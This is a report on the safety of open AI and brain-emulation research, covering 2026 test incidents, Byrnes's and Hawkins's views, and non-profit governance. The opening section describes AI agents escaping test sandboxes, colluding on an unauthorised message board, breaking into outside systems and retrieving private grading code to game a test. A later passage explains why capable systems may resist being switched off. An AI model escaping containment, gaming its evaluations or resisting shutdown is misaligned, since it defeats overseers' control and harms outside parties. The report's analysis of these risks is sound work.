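Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. A week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and American politicians were debating whether to ban Chinese open-weight models.

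### Break-ins by closed models

Keeping a model's weights private gives its developer some control over how customers use it. It gives much less protection when the model misbehaves in the developer's own tests, as happened several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), adds that five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved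 private grading code.

Outsiders learned a lot about this break-in because METR investigated how the agents behaved and reasoned. Hugging Face could also examine its own systems, but these would show only what the agents did there, not why. Other researchers can't download the model, run the test again with better isolation, or check METR's explanation of the agents' motives. More may come out in court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

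Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also blamed the models' behavior, judging that they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

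That account is fairly unflattering, which makes it more believable. But Anthropic both built and assessed the models, and outsiders without its records can't check its finding about concealment or know whether other incidents occurred. British government testers reported a separate incident, so outside testing can find problems in closed models when the developer allows it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

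Open models behave in similar ways. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how K3 used a configuration flaw to reach the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. According to Constantin, it was looking for the answers to a test.

All these break-ins happened during testing, which both open and closed developers need to do. Closed development therefore doesn't prevent this kind of harm, and assuming that it does would exaggerate the marginal risk of an open release. However, a closed developer can stop its agents, correct the test and retrain the model before customers use it. Once K3's weights were public, Moonshot could do this only for its own copies.

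### What outsiders have found in open models

Outside inspection is one of the main safety arguments for openness, and it has produced useful findings. The security firm Frontier Security made K3's escape public. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Users discovered that DeepSeek's model wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured how closely the model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

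Inspection can also give clues about training data that a developer hasn't published. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, records a scan that tested whether an earlier Kimi K2 model could reproduce excerpts from literature. The model did so in 180 of 256 checks, which suggests that many of the excerpts were in its training data.

Much of this work doesn't need the weights. The AVID scan used a copy hosted by the company Together, and researchers can put the same kinds of questions to a closed model. Researchers do need the weights to study a model's internal calculations or to test it without its safeguards. Having the weights also lets them repeat an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers regularly retire their models, so other researchers can't reproduce results that depend on them.

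Finding a flaw in an open model is easier than removing it. A programmer who finds a bug in open source software can often submit a fix, but removing a dangerous ability from a model may require retraining, and the old copies will remain in use. Outside inspection is therefore most useful when it helps people choose between models or leads the developer to improve the next one. It is a weaker reason to release a model that testers already know is dangerous.

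### Misuse of a brain-inspired algorithm

Monty adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse today, because ordinary image-recognition software can already identify objects such as mugs. The framework would be harder to apply to a much more capable successor. Testers can measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks because it has already learned to hack. A newly released learning algorithm would have few abilities of its own, so testers would have to estimate what people could teach it.

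Filtering like Moonshot's wouldn't help either, since users would choose what the system learned. The system would also have no trained refusals to remove. Seger and colleagues' advice to consider how people might modify a model would apply to nearly everything the system could do. Users would need time to train it, which might give defenders some warning, but Monty learns with so little computation that this delay could be short.

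Inspection should be easier in one respect, because people can read a short program but not trillions of weights. They could find mistakes in the learning method before anyone used it for something important. They would still have to examine each trained copy separately, because two systems running the same program could have learned very different things.

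## Is it safe to publish how the brain's algorithms work?

Once people can download a brain-like learning algorithm, its developer cannot control what they teach it. The important choices therefore come earlier, when researchers decide which discoveries about the brain to publish. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively favoured open research, assuming that people can make computers secure. Some AI safety researchers would publish almost none of these discoveries. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, would publish findings on how the brain's drives work but not on how the brain learns.

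### Why computer security matters

Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Anders Sandberg had co-written a 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation with Bostrom. Eckersley and Sandberg start from the fact that an emulated person is a program, which can run on any powerful enough computer.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley compared a billionaire with a wealthy emulation. A billionaire has to hire people and lead them well to get something done, and many billionaires would fail at this. An emulation could buy computers and run copies of itself on them, which would all want the same thing. A thousand times the computing power could mean a thousand times the capacity, with little need for management.

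Suppose a group runs 1,000 copies of a brain emulation on 1,000 servers. If computers are secure, the group has to buy or rent more servers to run more copies, and other people can notice this and refuse to sell. But if the copies can break into enough servers for their own number to grow by 10% a week, there will be about 142,000 of them after a year. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing power, and likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it.

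Whether openness helps or does harm could depend on how secure computers are. If they are secure, publishing the technology lets many groups run emulations at about the same time, so no group gains power by being the only one with them. Eckersley worried similarly that private development of AI in general could leave a few people in control. If computers are insecure, publication also gives the software to thieves, who can run hostile copies on every machine they capture. It also creates more groups with reason to fear each other. An emulation that expects an attack may decide to strike first, and Eckersley warned that such fights could escalate unexpectedly.

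Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation would run at half human speed today, and chips doubled in speed every two years, a ten-year delay would mean it started at 16 times human speed.

They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably there would already be scans of many different people when somebody worked out how to run them. If understanding came first, the first person scanned might fill the available computers with copies of themselves. This favours publishing scanning methods and connectomes early.

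Their recommendation of open science and open source software depends on the prediction that people can keep computers secure. They point to arguments for this prediction but don't treat it as settled.

### What the break-ins of 2026 change

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up to make it secure. Ordinary chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody had rigorously re-engineered them to resist modern attacks. He thought AI would run on insecure machines unless the hardware was fixed, and that AI companies had more reason to be first than to fix it.

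The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which reached even OpenAI's own research computers, suggest that he was right. The condition for openness doesn't hold today, and publishing a working human emulation now would be a terrible risk.

It could still hold later. The break-ins show that AI can exploit the mistakes in today's systems, but not that insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", as Eckersley and Sandberg put it. Defenders can use AI too, and EFF has suggested that automated searches for flaws could help to reduce attackers' advantage. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that defenders do better when they share vulnerability databases, security reviews and tools. Hugging Face makes its money from open AI, so its position is unsurprising, but it has also been attacked itself.

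Poor computer security also weakens the case for secrecy, because anyone who breaks into a closed laboratory's computers can steal its discoveries. A short algorithm is far easier to steal than trillions of weights. Both theft and publication are worrying, though theft would probably give the algorithm only to a few governments or criminal groups, whereas publication would give it to everybody.

Bostrom's worry about copied flaws also applies to shared software. Eckersley pointed out that one well-defended system may be very hard to break into, and thought it an open question whether a variety of systems is safer.

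The danger Eckersley and Sandberg describe arises when emulations run, which is probably decades away. Anyone who publishes early research is betting that security will have improved by then. That bet seems reasonable for a map of a fly's brain, but it becomes riskier as the published work gets closer to a working human emulation.

### The danger of getting halfway

Some AI safety researchers oppose emulation research even if computers are secure. They would welcome a faithful emulation of a decent person, who would start out with human values and might help to protect humanity from other AI. They object to what researchers would have to build first:

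1. Nobody will jump from nothing to a complete emulation. Researchers will first make partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron, a working patch of cortex or a whole mouse brain.
2. A partial emulation that captures an important part of human intelligence is useful to AI developers. They don't need it to be human, so they can enlarge it, fill the gaps with machine learning and train it for their own purposes.
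3. A project can't keep such discoveries secret for as long as it would take to finish.
4. The research therefore speeds up dangerous AI long before it produces a trustworthy person in a computer, if it ever does.

On this view, the research does harm when it is between about 5% and 95% of the way to an emulation. If a project has a 10% chance of finishing and does this harm whether or not it finishes, a complete emulation has to be worth more than ten times the harm to justify starting.

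Partial emulations will almost certainly come first. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that scientists don't agree on what would count as a good enough emulation, and one of its researchers, Davy Deng, thinks the most promising path starts with a small worm. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, and says that mouse and human brains are the next targets. Strictly speaking, even the fly simulation is only a partial emulation, because it relies on a wiring map.

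A project could in principle skip the partial stage by copying every physical detail of a brain without understanding any of it, but that would take an impractical amount of computing power. A program that simulates every electronic component of the 1972 arcade game Pong runs too slowly to play on a modern computer, although the same computer can easily run one that reproduces the game's logic. Researchers therefore have to find out which details matter, and that knowledge is useful to other people.

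Emulation projects will also have to guess at some mechanisms, because it may never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. They would probably train parts of the model until the whole thing behaved properly. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to make sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits possible. But it is much easier to find a mechanism that works than to find the one people have, so filling gaps this way could make the system more capable without making it more human. The result might act like a particular person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else as it learned. This is a serious problem for anyone who trusts emulations because they are copies of people.

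### Would AI developers want a partial emulation?

The claim that AI developers would benefit is more doubtful, because they have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far. Opponents of emulation research accept that developers have taken little, but argue that neuroscience hasn't yet produced many ideas worth using.

Some partial emulations wouldn't be worth taking either. One that reproduced only the fast electrical signals in a brain might talk like a person for half a minute, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn new ideas, because these depend on slower changes in the chemistry and shape of neurons. Even the opponents think it would be only roughly as useful as existing language models. So the dangerous discovery is how neurons change as they learn, and the argument doesn't apply to the large amount of brain research that studies other things.

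*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work or to be more trustworthy. It roughly estimates that investing $100 million before general AI arrives would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. Most of that reduction comes from a scenario in which emulations turn out to be very useful and a worldwide ban on AI development gives researchers time to finish them. If the memo is right, emulation research is less dangerous than its opponents fear, but there is also little reason to do it.

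Supporters of emulation reply that leaks hardly matter. If governments don't stop AI research, the large companies will reach superintelligence without help from neuroscience, and if governments do stop it, nobody will be allowed to use what leaks. The second claim is too optimistic, because a ban could control huge data centres much more easily than a few people using a published brain algorithm on ordinary computers.

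The supporters also have trouble explaining why they want an emulation. If human brains can do something important that AI can't, a project that puts this ability into a computer gives AI developers something new. If there is no such ability, an emulated person will add little to the AI that already exists. Supporters can answer that an emulated person would be easier to trust, since we know what people are like. But some people are dreadful, and Eckersley's list of risks includes people with dangerous personalities who gain power through emulation. Copying would give such a person more power than any dictator has had.

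Supporters have a better argument, which is that scientists can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, so they can measure progress and find mistakes before they try a human brain. They have no comparable test for whether a superintelligent AI has good values. Some supporters add that an AI derived from a chimpanzee's brain would probably be kinder than one derived from a language model. Both arguments assume that the careful project keeps control of the emulation. Someone else could take the mouse or chimpanzee emulation, enlarge its cortex and train it without caring what values it developed.

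### Could a project keep its discoveries secret?

Secrecy would be very difficult. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, and according to Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, they are scattered across academic laboratories. A secret project would have to hire many of them, duplicate much of the field's equipment and stop its staff from taking what they knew to other employers, perhaps for decades. Competitors would learn which approach works from even a rumour of success.

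The American effort to build the atomic bomb took only a few years, during a war, and Soviet spies still got the design. Emulation would probably take much longer.

Temporary secrecy can still be useful. In a field this small, a particular idea may depend on a handful of people, so one group could delay it by years by not publishing. Whether the delay justifies the harm to science depends on what the world would do with the extra time and on which idea is withheld. Byrnes has thought more than anyone else in the debate about which ideas to withhold.

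### Learning algorithms and innate drives

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) divides the brain into two kinds of machinery. The cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus run large-scale learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, among other things, produce the innate drives behind hunger, fear and the wish for company. The learning algorithms work out how the world behaves and how to get what a person wants, and the drives help determine what that is.

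AI engineers make a similar distinction in reinforcement learning between the reward function, which scores what the system does, and the learning algorithm, which finds ways to score highly. The same algorithm can learn to win at chess or to lose on purpose, depending on the reward function. If Byrnes is right, somebody who copied only the cortex would have a very powerful learning algorithm without a human reward function.

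He therefore wants scientists to understand the drives first, especially those behind human social instincts, and to work out the learning algorithms as long afterwards as possible. If the learning algorithms came first, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of general AI, and those who wanted to give their systems compassion wouldn't know how.

Scientists are working in the order Byrnes fears. He says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. The cortex is probably also easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, because its structure is fairly uniform. The other two contain hundreds of small circuits that each do a specific job.

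Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also call for a map of the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. They argue that training today's chatbots on people's ratings of their answers shapes what the models do but seems to leave their internal drives untouched. Byrnes had some part in the essay, so it isn't independent support.

Copying human social instincts could also be a mistake. Human drives include jealousy and aggression as well as kindness, and a complete published model of them would include all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) covers Byrnes's distinction between "social-instinct AGI", which would have some human-like drives, and "controlled AGI", which would want to do what its supervisors asked. Developers might prefer controlled AGI, but they would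 still need to know how to make a brain-like learner want anything in particular.

Others object that a person's values don't come only from innate drives. People reflect on what they want, change their minds and sometimes act against their instincts. A system much more intelligent than a person might do so in ways that nobody could predict from its original drives. To find out which values last, researchers may have to study learning and reasoning, which Byrnes would like them to put off. He could reply that good drives are a better start than none, and that parents have no other guarantee about how their children will turn out. This is a fair reply, but the comparison is limited because an AI system might become thousands of times more powerful than the people who built it.

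### Why Byrnes wants more brain maps

Byrnes is enthusiastic about brain mapping, even though he fears the cortex's algorithm. He thinks that a connectome would teach scientists little about how the cortex learns. A map of an adult's cortex mostly records what that person has learned, much as a language model's weights record the result of training. It would be hard to work out from the weights alone how engineers had trained the model. Scientists also have hundreds of thousands of papers about the cortex and a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so whatever a small sample of its wiring can reveal may already be public.

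Drives are different because much of their circuitry evolved for particular jobs, so the wiring itself is informative. Few laboratories study these circuits unless they matter to a well-known disease. There is plenty of data on hunger, for example, because of obesity. If the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories characterise about ten a year, the work will take centuries. A good wiring map would show researchers where to look first. Byrnes would like the map to include the chemical signals neurons use and to come from human brains, since human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's.

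More maps would also make emulation a more realistic prospect. Byrnes expects people to build brain-like AI before they can emulate a person. But if complete human connectomes were already available, emulation might follow soon after scientists understood the algorithms. With luck and good secrecy, emulations could exist for a few years before other brain-like AI. He admits that this approach might fail, because memories may depend on details that a connectome doesn't record. In a later review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, another researcher suggested that AI could study an emulation to infer human values, even if nobody ran it.

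Byrnes's hoped-for timeline now looks too optimistic. In 2023 he thought it wasn't crazy to expect a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. As of late 2026, the largest complete maps are still of fly brains.

Opponents of emulation research doubt that cortex maps are harmless, because a published mouse connectome could help somebody build a mouse emulation, and they suspect that AI developers could do a lot with one. They also distrust accepting slightly faster AI progress in exchange for better safety research, since AI safety researchers have made that trade before and sometimes mostly sped up AI. How people judge the trade depends heavily on how soon they expect general AI. Someone who expects a 30-year pause in AI development wouldn't give up two years of it for an extra 0.1% chance of making general AI safe. Starting to map now makes more sense to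 people who think general AI will probably arrive within 20 years, whatever governments do.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives a more general reason for caution. Some people propose speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but he finds that thoughtful people often disagree about which are which. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also tempt that country to attack first. Some people think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, while others think they are obviously dangerous. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds. Connectomics needs such reassessment too, because Byrnes's case depends on his own theory of the brain, which he says isn't a consensus view.

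Publishing brain maps one region at a time could reduce the disagreement. A laboratory could map the hypothalamus and brainstem first and release that data immediately. If Byrnes is wrong about how little the cortex data reveals, researchers would still have time to find out before anyone released a map of a whole human cortex.

Byrnes has worked as a research fellow at Astera, Nielsen's institute. He is therefore warning against some of the brain-inspired AI research his institute has paid for, which makes it hard to accuse him of defending his employer. He would also dispute the hope of Astera's chief executive, Jed McCaleb, that brain-like systems will naturally be more aligned with human thinking. In Byrnes's theory, their alignment depends on which parts of the brain they copy, and most engineers are copying the learning parts.

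### Would a cortex want anything?

Jeff Hawkins agrees that the learning and the drives are separate, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world, and that a model has no goals of its own. He compares it to a map, which a general can use to plan an attack or a trader can use to find customers. The urges to survive, reproduce and dominate come from older parts of the brain. Engineers can leave these out, so Hawkins sees no reason for an intelligent machine to want to take over. He worries more about what people might do with such machines.

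Byrnes reviewed the book in 2021 and accepted that a model alone has no goals, but objected that people will want machines that run companies and invent medicines. A machine can do these things only if something makes it prefer some outcomes to others. Even Monty has to choose where to move its sensors. A capable system pursuing a long-term goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even without an urge to dominate, because both help with almost any goal. Leaving out human drives would also leave out the ones that make most people reluctant to hurt each other.

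Hawkins replies, in effect, that engineers will choose sensible goals and build in safeguards. This is harder when a system learns for itself. Its model of the world consists of patterns that nobody has labelled, so an engineer who wants it to protect people has to find what it has learned about people, connect the goal to that, and make sure the connection survives further learning.

Hawkins's map analogy is a poor argument for publishing, though he is probably right that learning alone doesn't produce a lust for power. If the danger depends on who uses the map, it matters a great deal that Monty's licence lets anyone copy the software and give it any goals they like. This does little harm for now, but the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a talk by Hawkins, lists more capabilities and a larger community among the goals for 2026.

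### How open projects would manage the risk

In January 2026, some followers of the Thousand Brains Project discussed the question in a thread on its forum, *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, which drew 18 replies. One participant accepted that the technology will need some guidance as it advances, and suggested a working group that might distribute ready-trained models. The participant expected people to remove the safeguards from some of these models, and called this an "unavoidable tradeoff" of open source. The participant still preferred this approach to trusting large technology companies, and doubted that lawmakers could control what such companies do in private.

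The participant had tried to steer an open project before. In 2013 they co-founded A3Wasteland, a modification for the military video game Arma 3, under a strict copyleft licence. More than a hundred communities ran their own versions, and some made changes that spoiled the game for players. The participant couldn't forbid this, but the communities were competing to have the latest features, so the participant put corrections into the regular updates and explained them to the larger communities. Most accepted the corrections, and a minority refused.

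This describes well how a popular open project keeps some influence, but the method would work less well for powerful AI. The communities accepted the changes because they wanted the next update, so the method fails once somebody else has a better version. Monty's licence allows a rich company to build one and keep it private. The method also leaves a minority who refuse the changes, which is only a nuisance in a video game, but with a dangerous algorithm the harm would come from that minority.

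Carboncopies (2025), a non-profit that promotes and researches whole brain emulation, is far less worried. On its website, Wong (2024) argues in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* that an emulation almost certainly won't take over the world. In Wong's view, an emulated criminal would think at human speed, so the authorities would have time to respond. Making a hundred copies of a person wouldn't give them an understanding of nuclear physics. An emulation that ran much faster would probably get bored with its plans. Anyone who still wanted to do harm would reveal themselves by using huge amounts of power and buying suspicious amounts of hardware. Wong adds that early emulation work will be open source and that the field's best people will watch it closely.

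Most of these arguments are unconvincing. Copies don't have to be cleverer than the original to be dangerous, as Eckersley's example of a thousand loyal workers shows. If the copies get bored, their owner can start a fresh one every morning. And experts can't closely monitor an open source program, because anyone can run it in private.

The argument about power consumption is stronger, at least for the first emulations, which would probably need large computers, but it doesn't apply to brain-inspired AI. Hawkins lists low power and minimal training data among his project's principles, and Flourish is also aiming for very low power use. If they succeed, a dangerous system could use less electricity than an old light bulb, too little for anyone to notice on the grid. Wong also considers only finished emulations of people, not the partial ones that would come first.

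### Who would publish what

The table applies each position to four kinds of findings. "Probably" marks an answer inferred from someone's general argument rather than stated directly.

| | Connectome data | Neuron models | Learning rules | Models of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley and Sandberg | Probably, and ideally before anyone fully understands the brain | Yes, if people can keep computers secure | Probably, on the same condition | Probably, on the same condition |
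| Opponents of emulation research | Probably not, if it makes emulation easier | No, if they are accurate over long periods | No | Probably harmless, but unlikely to make AI safe |
| Byrnes | Yes, especially for the hypothalamus and brainstem | Probably only if they don't reveal how the cortex learns | No, or as late as possible | Yes, as early as possible |
| Hawkins | Probably | Probably | Yes; his project already does | Probably, but he sees no need to build human drives into machines |
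| Wong, for Carboncopies | Probably | Yes, as part of open source emulation | Probably | Probably |
| The forum participant | No stated view | No stated view | Yes, with a group to guide how people use them | No stated view |

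## How are non-profit AI developers governed?

Whoever controls a developer decides whether it publishes a brain map, a learning rule or nothing. Shareholders can usually replace a company's directors, but a non-profit has no shareholders, so outsiders have very little power over its board. But if the project is open, outsiders already have the code and can develop it separately if they dislike how the leaders run the project.

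### What the law requires

In the United States, state law governs non-profits as corporations, and federal tax law gives some of them privileges. *Governance*, by Neuromatch, a non-profit that teaches neuroscience online, explains that the organisation must have a board and bylaws, which define how directors vote and who controls the money. A non-profit can separately apply for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. One arm of the AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI, is a non-profit but is still waiting for a decision on its exemption.

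A 501(c)(3) organisation and its directors have these main obligations:

- The organisation must pursue purposes such as science, education or charity, and its founding documents must state them.
- Founders, directors and other insiders can't share in any surplus, and their salaries have to be reasonable. At a public charity, an insider who takes too much owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they don't return it.
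- Directors have to make informed decisions and put the organisation's interests before their own. In many states they also have a duty to stay faithful to its purpose.
- If the organisation closes, whatever remains after it has paid its debts must go to another charitable or public purpose.

A non-profit developer's stated purpose can leave its directors free to choose between open and closed development. If the purpose is "to advance brain-inspired AI for the public benefit", directors could publish a powerful algorithm or keep it secret, since they could honestly believe that either choice benefits the public. Courts rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision and had nothing to gain from it personally. Founders who want a binding commitment to openness have to write it into the purpose or into a contract, such as a grant agreement.

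The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's purpose. If a charity's board broke a promise to publish its research, a programmer who had relied on that promise generally couldn't sue over the charity's purpose, and neither could most donors, unless their gift came with a right to sue. Another director could sue, but directors seldom sue their colleagues. Attorneys general have few lawyers for charities and spend much of their time on fraud, so they are unlikely to take up a dispute about whether an algorithm is safe to release. They pay more attention when billions of dollars are involved, as they did with OpenAI. The federal tax authorities can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but this hurts the charity without improving its leadership.

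The law also treats an organisation differently if most of its money comes from one person. To count as a public charity, it usually has to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and gifts from any one private donor count only up to 2% of the total. If a charity raises $9.5 million from one billionaire and $500,000 from small donors, only $700,000 counts as public support. That is 7% of the total, so it would normally be a private foundation, with stricter rules on deals with insiders. It would also have to name its large donors in its annual tax return, which anyone can read. Public charities can keep those names private, but their returns still list the directors and the highest salaries.

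### Control of the organisation and control of the code

The board controls the organisation. It hires the executive director, approves the budget and usually decides what happens to the name and any patents. The maintainers control the official version of the code, because only they can accept changes to it. Everyone else can suggest changes, which is often what people mean when they call a project "community-run", and can do whatever the licence allows with their own copies.

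Open source projects are governed in several ways. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how these projects define and document roles, describes a steering committee at Crossplane that owns the project's vision and decides how collaborators become maintainers. At another project, Zellij, the founder makes the strategic decisions and keeps a veto. Programmers call such a founder a "benevolent dictator for life". A charity or a company could leave decisions about its code to a benevolent dictator or to an elected committee, however good its own board is.

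### A founder's project that became a charity

When the Thousand Brains Project announced its split from Numenta, it said that it could now choose directors who shared its goals, and that no company could buy it and shelve the research. It said grants would also be simpler, because Numenta's investors were interested in a different technology. These are good reasons, since a charity has no owners who could sell it.

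The announcement implies that the existing board appoints new directors, which is usual for a charity without voting members. The founder, Jeff Hawkins, sits on the board and is its research adviser, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*. Thousand Brains Project's *New TBP Board Members* names four more directors: Harry Saal, Ed Colligan, Tricia Tomlinson and Max Bennett. Colligan co-founded the computer company Handspring with Hawkins in the 1990s, and Bennett wrote a popular book on the evolution of intelligence. A board that was chosen for its agreement with the project's goals and includes an old business partner of the founder may be slow to tell him he is wrong, even if its members are excellent directors.

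The Thousand Brains Project's *Governance* sets out a hierarchy for managing the project's code. Contributors report problems and propose changes. A small group of maintainers reviews the proposals, and a Lead Maintainer decides when they can't agree. Only maintainers can nominate new maintainers, and the Lead Maintainer can refuse a nomination. The executive director picks the Lead Maintainer, so the board has some control of the code through the director it employs.

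Small fixes go straight to the maintainers. Anyone who wants to change something fundamental, such as Monty's architecture or the messages its modules exchange, has to follow the procedure in Thousand Brains Project's *Request For Comments (RFC)*:

1. The author writes a proposal and submits it publicly.
2. A maintainer becomes the author's contact, and anyone can comment.
3. When the arguments are clear, a maintainer proposes to accept or reject it and opens a final comment period. Not everyone has to agree, but there shouldn't be a strong consensus the other way.
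4. The period lasts until every maintainer has approved or abstained. Substantial new arguments send the proposal back for more discussion.

After acceptance, the maintainers still decide whether the finished code goes into Monty, and the project expects them to have "a strong bias" towards its design philosophy. Outsiders can get a fair hearing and a written explanation, but they don't get a vote. This is a reasonable way to keep the research programme coherent, because Monty is meant to test one theory of the cortex, and a majority of contributors could easily turn it into an ordinary neural network.

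The project's best-documented funder is the Gates Foundation. Hawkins says in Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* that the foundation approached Numenta. The foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists a commitment of $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024, or about $1.35 million a year. The grant was for an AI platform with affordable uses in global health and beyond, mainly in poorer countries. The project's work on ultrasound fits this purpose well, though the researchers might have chosen it anyway.

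The grant's stated term ended in spring 2026. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), Viviane Clay set out priorities for the rest of the year and reported that a new engineer had joined, so the project presumably had other money or some of the grant left. If the money ran out, the staff would have to leave and the official version of Monty would probably stop improving. The published code would remain free, and Numenta's patent pledge doesn't depend on the charity's survival.

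### An institute with one donor

Jed McCaleb co-founded Astera, funds it and is its chief executive. Astera has not said in its research announcements who appoints its board or whether the board could overrule him. The law requires directors to put the charity first even when the donor disagrees, but Astera's directors know that McCaleb can stop giving.

Astera's staff and leaders decide which research to accept. Outsiders can join as employees or through a residency programme, which McCaleb says is open to people with early-stage projects in neuroscience and AI. These routes give a few talented people a lot of support but, unlike a public code repository, they aren't open to everyone.

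McCaleb's promise of more than $1 billion over a decade averages at least $100 million a year, roughly 75 times the annual rate of the Gates grant. Astera would keep any money he has already given, but he might not be able to give the rest if his fortune shrank, which is a real possibility because he made it in cryptocurrency. If the money stopped, outsiders would have only what Astera had already published, which is another reason for it to publish early.

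### Volunteer collectives

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group of people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, and later became a non-profit. BigScience, which trained BLOOM, was a temporary collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how the two groups made decisions, based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects.

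The researchers started with the 250 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, counting only families in which people had adapted the original model more than 100 times. This list included many companies but no community projects, so they added some they already knew. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript, and a second checked the labels. Few new themes were appearing by the tenth interview, but they did seven more to include a wider range of projects.

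They found five forms of governance:

| Form | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company's staff; users can make requests |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo | The institute, though partners and donors have influence |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations | The partners, under an agreement that gives each a role |
| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia | A core group; volunteers can run projects of their own |
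| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company holding the final say |

The projects with the most volunteers still kept the biggest decisions within a small group. EleutherAI's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the core team listens to the community but makes the decisions on its two main software libraries. Thousands of people use one of these libraries in working products, which a careless change could break. EleutherAI is much looser about other projects. Volunteers start them in its chat channels, and when the staff like an idea but have no time for it, they sometimes ask the person who suggested it to lead the work.

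BigScience's volunteers came from more than 250 organisations. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time, only they dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and the company's chief scientific officer had the final say. The EleutherAI interviewee thought that governing by committee had slowed BigScience down and produced compromises instead of agreement. This criticism is plausible, even though it comes from a rival, because a team training a large model makes many choices that it can't easily reverse halfway through.

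SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, has an online community of about 100 active members and 3,500 less active ones. Members built data-collection tools and gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text, but the founders made the critical decisions about training. In Aya, a multilingual project with over 3,000 contributors, volunteers could choose how involved to be and could take leading roles. Aya's organiser was the non-profit arm of Cohere, an AI company, which may be why Linåker and colleagues classify the project as backed by a non-profit in one place and by a company in another. Knowing that a developer is labelled a non-profit therefore doesn't reliably tell readers who has influence.

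The timing of participation matters as much as its extent. Most outside work happened after release, when people adapted and tested finished models. Before release, the teams mainly worked with selected partners. But Tan and colleagues note that developers make many of the decisions that affect safety earlier, when they choose the data and run the first stage of training. Volunteers therefore tend to arrive after those decisions. Linåker and colleagues were struck by how little their interviewees talked about safety, apart from copyright and data licensing.

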